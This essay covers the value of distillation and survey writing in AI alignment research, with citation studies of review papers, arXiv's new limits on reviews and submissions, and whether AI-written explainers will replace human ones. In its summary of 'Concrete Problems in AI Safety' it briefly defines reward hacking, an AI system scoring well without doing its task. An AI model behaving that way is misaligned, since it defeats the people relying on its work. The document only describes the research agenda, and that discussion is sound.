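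Someone replied that many people who want to do alignment research would not be very good at it, and that some of them might achieve more as distillers. A user named "grant" on the Effective Altruism Forum sees nearly the opposite problem, which is that good distillers need much the same skills as good researchers, so most of them become researchers for status or impact. A newcomer can still write something good but not great if a senior researcher checks it, and checking takes far less time than writing.

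If grant and "Research Debt" are right about the skills, the field loses a researcher for every excellent full-time distiller. The field loses very little if the other reply is right, but distillers' work will tend to need checking. The case for hiring distillers is strongest for people who explain much better than they do research. Such people surely exist, though nobody in these discussions estimates how many.

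A further objection, to distilling as a full-time job, is older than Wentworth's post. Under *Announcing AASAA*, a commenter wrote that the best explanations they knew came from researchers who explained part-time, and suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, should make its researchers spend half their time explaining. Another commenter replied that universities do something similar, and sometimes get teachers who hate teaching. Rota's examples, Hilbert and Feller, were both researchers, and so is Olah, which supports the objection. But hardly anyone has worked as a full-time distiller, so most great explanations would come from part-timers even if full-timers were better at explaining.

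A milder worry is that hiring distillers would excuse researchers from explaining their own work. It came from a mathematician who works in two branches of geometry, one of which expects authors to explain while the other tolerates incomplete explanations. People in the second branch can sometimes move faster as a result, but the mathematician was still sceptical of asking less of researchers.

Some readers disliked the word "distillation" because distilling in chemistry removes the excess and leaves something concentrated, whereas a good explanation often adds examples, diagrams and a second way of saying the same thing. One proposed "pedagogy", and another thought "dilution" was more accurate. Defenders answered that an explainer does remove jargon to leave the main ideas, and that pedagogy also covers matters such as how long a lecture should be. LessWrong's topic page uses both terms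 in its title, *Distillation & Pedagogy*. The complaint has some practical relevance, because a writer who takes the metaphor literally will produce a summary, when a dense paper often needs expanding.

Distillers also risk their reputations. One commenter had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, crediting the author for the ideas and structure. When they asked about it on an academic forum on Reddit, several people called it plagiarism. The commenter had said they would "publish" the piece, which some took to mean in a journal, but the hostility continued after they explained. Another reader found this reaction unusual and thought a sentence of credit would nearly always be enough.

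### Breaking even with 300 readers

An explainer on a narrow alignment topic might have 300 readers, far fewer than Olah's articles. If it takes 80 hours (4,800 minutes) to write, it has to save each reader 16 minutes for the field to recover that time, but the figure depends heavily on who the readers are.

| Assumption | Minutes each counted reader must save |
|---|---|
| 80 hours of writing, 300 readers | 16 |
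| Only 100 of the 300 would otherwise have read the original | 48 |
| 300 readers, but the writer would have spent 40 of the hours learning the topic anyway | 8 |
| 80 hours of writing, 50 readers | 96 |

The other 200 readers in the second row don't save time, because they would never have read the original. They may still learn something valuable, which the sum leaves out. The sum also leaves out newcomers. If one explainer in twenty brought in a researcher who would otherwise have done something else, and that person worked 1,600 hours in their first year, those hours would equal the writing time of all twenty. Nor does the sum include the errors that distillers find. A distiller who finds a flaw that would have wasted a month of work for each of three researchers has saved the field about 480 hours, enough to offset the time spent writing six explainers, even if nobody reads them.

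But a bad explainer can waste more time than it took to write. If 300 people each waste 20 minutes on one, they lose 100 hours. An hour of a senior researcher's time is also worth more than an hour of a beginner's, which favors beginners who explain things to experts over experts who explain things to beginners. The adjunct role looks good by this measure even with very few readers, because much of the benefit is the time it saves the researcher. If a distiller had saved Wentworth one of his two months, that alone could have made up for 80 hours of work.

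### Distillation as a job

There was some demand for distillers in 2022. One researcher answered Wentworth's post by offering to pay distillers, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was hiring people who would distil as part of their work. The infra-Bayesianism researchers had advertised a job that sounded to one reader like that of an adjunct distiller. The Long-Term Future Fund was already paying someone to translate AI safety texts into Russian. But the FTX Future Fund, the other funder Wentworth had named, collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed it.

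Four years later, distillation is a recognised kind of work, but jobs devoted to it are still hard to find. *Contributing to AI Safety* (2026), a career guide on a personal blog, lists distillation and communication as one of six roles in the field and says that people often combine it with another. It lists skills to build for the other five roles, but none for distillation. It says that MATS (formerly SERI MATS) still runs, but describes it as a research fellowship, and none of the entry programmes it recommends is specifically for distillers.

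According to the guide, independent researchers and distillers usually rely on grants, which have become more selective. Public statements from funders about hiring distillers are hard to find, and one blogger's guide is weak evidence of what they would pay for. Still, the guide is consistent with Wentworth's expectation that people like Xu would distil for a while or alongside something else. Anyone planning to specialise also has to consider how long the work will last. In *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls summarising the evidence on a topic "good work with a time limit", since he expects AI to do it equally well within a few years.

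## Survey papers and explainers now that AI can write them

If AI learns to summarise evidence as well as Scott Alexander expects, people who write surveys may lose their readers. They have more to lose if people really do remember surveys better than research, as Rota claimed. Rota gave only examples, but other researchers have since analysed the citations of millions of papers, and most of their findings support him.

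### How often people cite reviews

In *Overcitation and overrepresentation of review papers in the most cited papers*, Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero (2018) compared survey papers, also called review articles, with research articles in the 35 largest fields of a database of scientific journals. They counted citations in 2016 for papers published in 2000, 2005 and 2010. On average, a review had 2.95 times as many citations as a research article.

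The citation gap between reviews and research articles also grows with time. For papers published in 2000, the ratio was 2.2 after one year and 3.13 after 15 years. Citations to research articles peak after about three years and then drop, while citations to reviews rise slowly and last longer. This supports Rota's claim, which is about the long run.

Reviews are even more over-represented among the most cited papers.

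| Field, 2000–2015 | Reviews as a share of all publications | Share of the most cited 1% | Share of the most cited 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 10.89% | 51.2% | 83.8% |
| 35 largest fields | 4.25% | 21.8% | 41.0% |
| Electrical engineering | 0.47% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Mathematics | 0.14% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

Rota didn't say how often expository papers become influential, but these figures give an estimate. The database has only 448 mathematics reviews, and about 35 of them, or nearly 8%, reached the top 1% of their field, compared with 1% of mathematics publications in general. But reviews made up just over 1% of the most cited mathematics papers, and only two of the 32 papers in the top 0.01%. Rota put the expository share of the most influential mathematical writings at half or more. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the database covers journals and his best examples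 are books.

The advantage of reviews may also be smaller than it looks. Until 2010 the database labelled any paper with more than 100 references a review, so it misfiled some long research papers. The study also doesn't compare reviews and research by the same author, and journals often invite eminent people to write reviews. Even if the threefold advantage is real, it would not make up for the fivefold effort that Olah estimated for a tutorial.

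Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero found that reviews tend to have the largest citation advantage in fields that publish few of them. These fields may have too few reviews, which would support the complaint that researchers write too little exposition, or other fields may have too many. But mathematics, which has the smallest share of reviews of all 35 fields, also has one of the smallest gaps in average citations.

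### What happens to the papers a review covers

McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, asked whether a review draws attention to the papers it cites or takes attention from them. They collected 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals as reviews; the editors of these journals invite experts to survey a field. They modelled how many citations a paper receives each year, given its age, journal, length and references, and estimated how that number changes after a review cites it. The model also accounts for how often reviewers could have cited a paper but did not, since the papers reviewers choose may differ from the rest.

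In the baseline estimate, a paper gets about 11% fewer citations each year after its first review, and about 30% fewer after its third. When McMahan and McFarland predicted the effect for each reviewed paper separately, the median loss was larger, at nearly 40% per review. About 30% of the papers gained citations, but citations more than doubled for fewer than 4%.

McMahan and McFarland's explanation is that later authors cite the review instead of the papers in it. The few papers that benefit tend to be those that connect separate clusters of research, and they become the standard references for the whole topic. Even a paper in an ideal position gains only slightly more than a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality, a measure of how often authors cite it alongside other important papers. Similar topics that nobody reviewed changed in the same direction, so some of the change would have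 happened without a review.

A survey takes some of its fame from the papers it covers, much as Kummer's theorem now bears Hilbert's name. Rota's advice still holds, since a mathematician who wants to be remembered gains either way. But this weakens any argument from citation counts that a field should fund more surveys, because some of those citations would otherwise have gone to the papers surveyed.

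Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper is remembered or used. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero point out that some authors cite a review because that is easier than reading and judging the original papers. They mention a questionnaire in which Norwegian researchers said citations overstated the value of their own reviews. People also stop citing ideas that everyone knows. Physicists, for example, rarely cite Hilbert when they use a Hilbert space. A paper that loses citations after a review may therefore have been forgotten, or its result may have become common knowledge.

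Oderinwale suggests measuring how long readers spend with an explanation and how much their understanding improves. These measures would be closer to what a funder needs to know, and an explainer that people use but never cite would get credit.

A review also gives its authors a good deal of power over which papers survive. A post about the study on the LSE Impact Blog warns that this could reinforce existing barriers in science, such as those based on gender or race. It also says it is hard to imagine how anyone could make sense of a growing literature without reviews.

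### Three surveys in AI safety

One of the best-known papers in AI safety is largely a survey. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, divides the ways an AI system could cause accidents into five problems:

- **Side effects:** the system does damage that its objective doesn't mention.
- **Reward hacking:** it finds a way to score well without doing the task.
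- **Scalable oversight:** people can't afford to check everything it does.
- **Safe exploration:** it has to try new things without causing a disaster.
- **Distributional shift:** it meets situations unlike those it was trained on.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews earlier work on each problem, proposes experiments and uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Its main contribution was to sort scattered worries into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, and researchers still use its terms. This fits the claim, made a year later in "Research Debt", that a good explanation can transform an idea. But the paper is also a research agenda, so its fame, like that of the *Zahlbericht*, is not a clean test of Rota's claim.

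*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Jiaming Ji and many co-authors, mostly at Peking University, is a more conventional survey. It organises the field around four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It separates "forward" alignment (training a system to have the right aims) from "backward" alignment (checking and governing the resulting system). These categories are new, but most of the research it describes was done by other people.

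The International AI Safety Report has a different audience, government officials. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of about 100 experts who write it. The second edition came out in February 2026. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, without recommending particular policies. Counting citations would leave out much of its use, because officials who read it seldom write papers.

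### arXiv's new limits

*Concrete Problems* and the 2023 survey both appeared on arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. According to *Attention Authors*, arXiv's announcement of 31 October 2025, it now takes computer science surveys and other review articles, as well as position papers (which argue for an opinion), only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to send proof, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it.

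arXiv, quoted by 404 Media, said its computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which language models had made easy to produce, and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. It had not often accepted reviews, but had made exceptions for interesting ones by researchers it knew. Other sections may adopt the same practice if they see a similar surge in reviews.

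The rule probably keeps few good surveys from readers in the end, but it delays them, and a survey of a fast-moving field can be out of date by the time peer reviewers accept it. *Concrete Problems*, which is part survey and part agenda, might have been delayed too. Other kinds of exposition are easier to post. arXiv's general guide, *Policies for specific content types*, lists books and lecture notes among the content arXiv typically accepts.

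A year later, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a second limit. From 1 October, nobody could submit more than two papers a month to arXiv, in any field. Monthly submissions had doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets in a single month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

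Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the volunteer moderators' time. Other authors can wait days or weeks as a result. The submission cap may not stop every heavy user, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

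The cap hardly matters to someone who only writes surveys, because few people write three good ones in a month. It matters more to a researcher who also has results to publish. Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers count towards the cap, so an author who submits a survey without proof of peer review can lose half of a month's allowance.

Avasthi objects to the cap because it ties the amount of science that enters the record to the time moderators have, even though AI is helping some people do research faster. This is a fair complaint about research papers, but it is weaker for surveys because a field that can use many more results has little use for a tenth survey of the same topic.

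### What AI can explain on request

The case against human-written explainers is that someone who wants to understand a topic can ask an AI system, get an answer written for their level and keep asking questions. If the answers are good, explanations are no longer scarce, and much of the argument for paying people to write them goes away.

AI systems could already answer research questions fairly well in 2024. That year, for *OpenScholar*, Akari Asai and colleagues had scientists compare expert-written answers with answers from AI systems that first searched a library of papers. The scientists preferred the AI's answer 51% of the time when the system ran on a small model and 70% of the time when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without the search, they preferred GPT-4o's answer only 32% of the time. These answers were much shorter than a survey, and readers can prefer an answer that is wrong. But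 GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result probably understates what AI can do.

The blogger dynomight, in *Will the explainer post go extinct?*, lists seven reasons why people still read explainers by humans, then argues that six of them are weak:

- **AI writing is boring.** Companies could probably fix this, and someone who just wants to know why vitamin D counts as a steroid cares more about clarity than style.
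- **Readers feel they know the author.** As a guess, this applies to 40% of readers and supplies 40% of their motivation, or 16% of the total. It also does little for new writers, whom nobody knows yet.
- **Human authors risk their reputations.** If AI were more accurate, most people would learn to trust it within weeks.
- **People can boast about what they have read, and can discuss it with others who have read it.** These two reasons keep the *Iliad* alive, but a new explainer can't become a shared text if nobody has another reason to read it.
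- **Habits change slowly.** This might buy explainers a few years.

Dynomight expects human-written explainers to mostly die out once AI is as accurate as good human sources. In the post, dynomight complains that AI answers about heritability were gibberish, but those answers came from earlier models, and AI has improved a lot since. Dynomight thinks the shift to AI explainers would be great for readers, because everyone would have better explanations of almost everything.

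This argument seems right for most blog posts, but the point about shared texts is stronger for surveys than dynomight allows. An institution can give people a reason to read a new text, as governments did for the International AI Safety Report and the German Mathematical Society did for Hilbert's report. If officials from thirty countries each asked a chatbot about AI risk, they might all get accurate answers and still have no common list of risks to negotiate over. An AI system could still draft the shared text, as long as a panel that people trust checks the draft and signs it.

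Dynomight also notes that once someone publishes a better explanation, AI companies can train on it, and their models can then repeat the ideas without naming the author. The explanation might help more people while fewer of them learn who wrote it. This is a problem for Rota's advice, which assumes that people remember the author of a text they use. That assumption would no longer hold, even if exposition stayed as useful as ever.

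### Choosing what to explain

Some of dynomight's readers replied with an eighth reason, that they follow a blogger to find out about things they would never have thought to ask about. An AI system that answers every question perfectly doesn't help with this unless it can also suggest good questions.

In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes expanding someone's comment about the science in the novel *Dune* into a short essay, which took about an hour with an AI model's help. A prompt with two sentences of content was enough for the model to write something decent. Gwern concludes that increasingly "the bottleneck to writing is simply having a good idea", and adds that most people and current models can't come up with even two such sentences.

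Gwern's own experience suggests that the second half of this is too strong. Gwern asked several models for ideas for a poem, and one produced a striking image of burning coal as unravelled sunlight that powers the model's own chips. Gwern thought the poem around it was bad but built a better one on the image. The model had a good idea, and the human contribution was to notice it among the failures. Recognizing good ideas may be a scarcer skill than producing them in exposition too, where a writer has to pick the one analogy out of ten that doesn't mislead.

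Gwern also has a rule for choosing topics, which is to write something down after explaining it three times. This is a sensible test for explainers because it shows that people want the explanation and that existing ones haven't satisfied them.

Avasthi's post about arXiv was written in a similar way. Avasthi gave Anthropic's model Claude a list of grievances and ideas, had it organise them, then argued with it and revised the draft. If this becomes normal, explainers will take much less time to write. An explainer with 300 readers that takes an hour to write needs to save each reader only 12 seconds to make up for the writing time, compared with 16 minutes if it takes 80 hours. However, it has to save them that time compared with asking an AI themselves.

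Such partnerships may not last. Dynomight compares them to chess, where teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for a while after 1997, but within 15 to 20 years the humans no longer added anything.

### More papers to digest

AI also increases the number of results that someone has to explain. Gwern describes research as a series of stages that must all succeed: having an idea, running the experiment, analysing it, writing it up and submitting it. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, one attempt in 32 becomes a paper. If AI makes the last two stages certain, one in eight does, and the same researchers publish four times as many papers without having better ideas.

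The arXiv figures can't show how much of the growth is of this kind, but Boboris and Gault both say AI is also speeding up research. Gault reports that arXiv is seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers.

If someone spent ten hours a month keeping up with a field in 2024, and that field has since grown at arXiv's average rate, they would now need twenty. In arXiv's artificial intelligence category, where Avasthi says submissions grew more than sixfold, they would need over sixty. AI summaries could reduce this time by making each paper quicker to read, but a reader with sixty accurate summaries still has to work out which papers repeat each other and which ones matter.

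A good survey sorts through the literature once for everybody. It can combine five papers from one study into a single result and leave out papers that add nothing. Hundreds of surveys a month don't save readers that work, because readers then have to choose among the surveys. The supply of surveys was growing long before language models. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero counted one review for every 34 research articles in 1990 and one for every 17 in 2015.

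The loss of citations that McMahan and McFarland measured looks more useful in this light. A review that leads people to stop reading most of the papers it covers saves them time, as long as its authors picked the right papers to keep. As the number of papers grows, a good selection saves readers more time, but more good work goes unread if the selection is bad.
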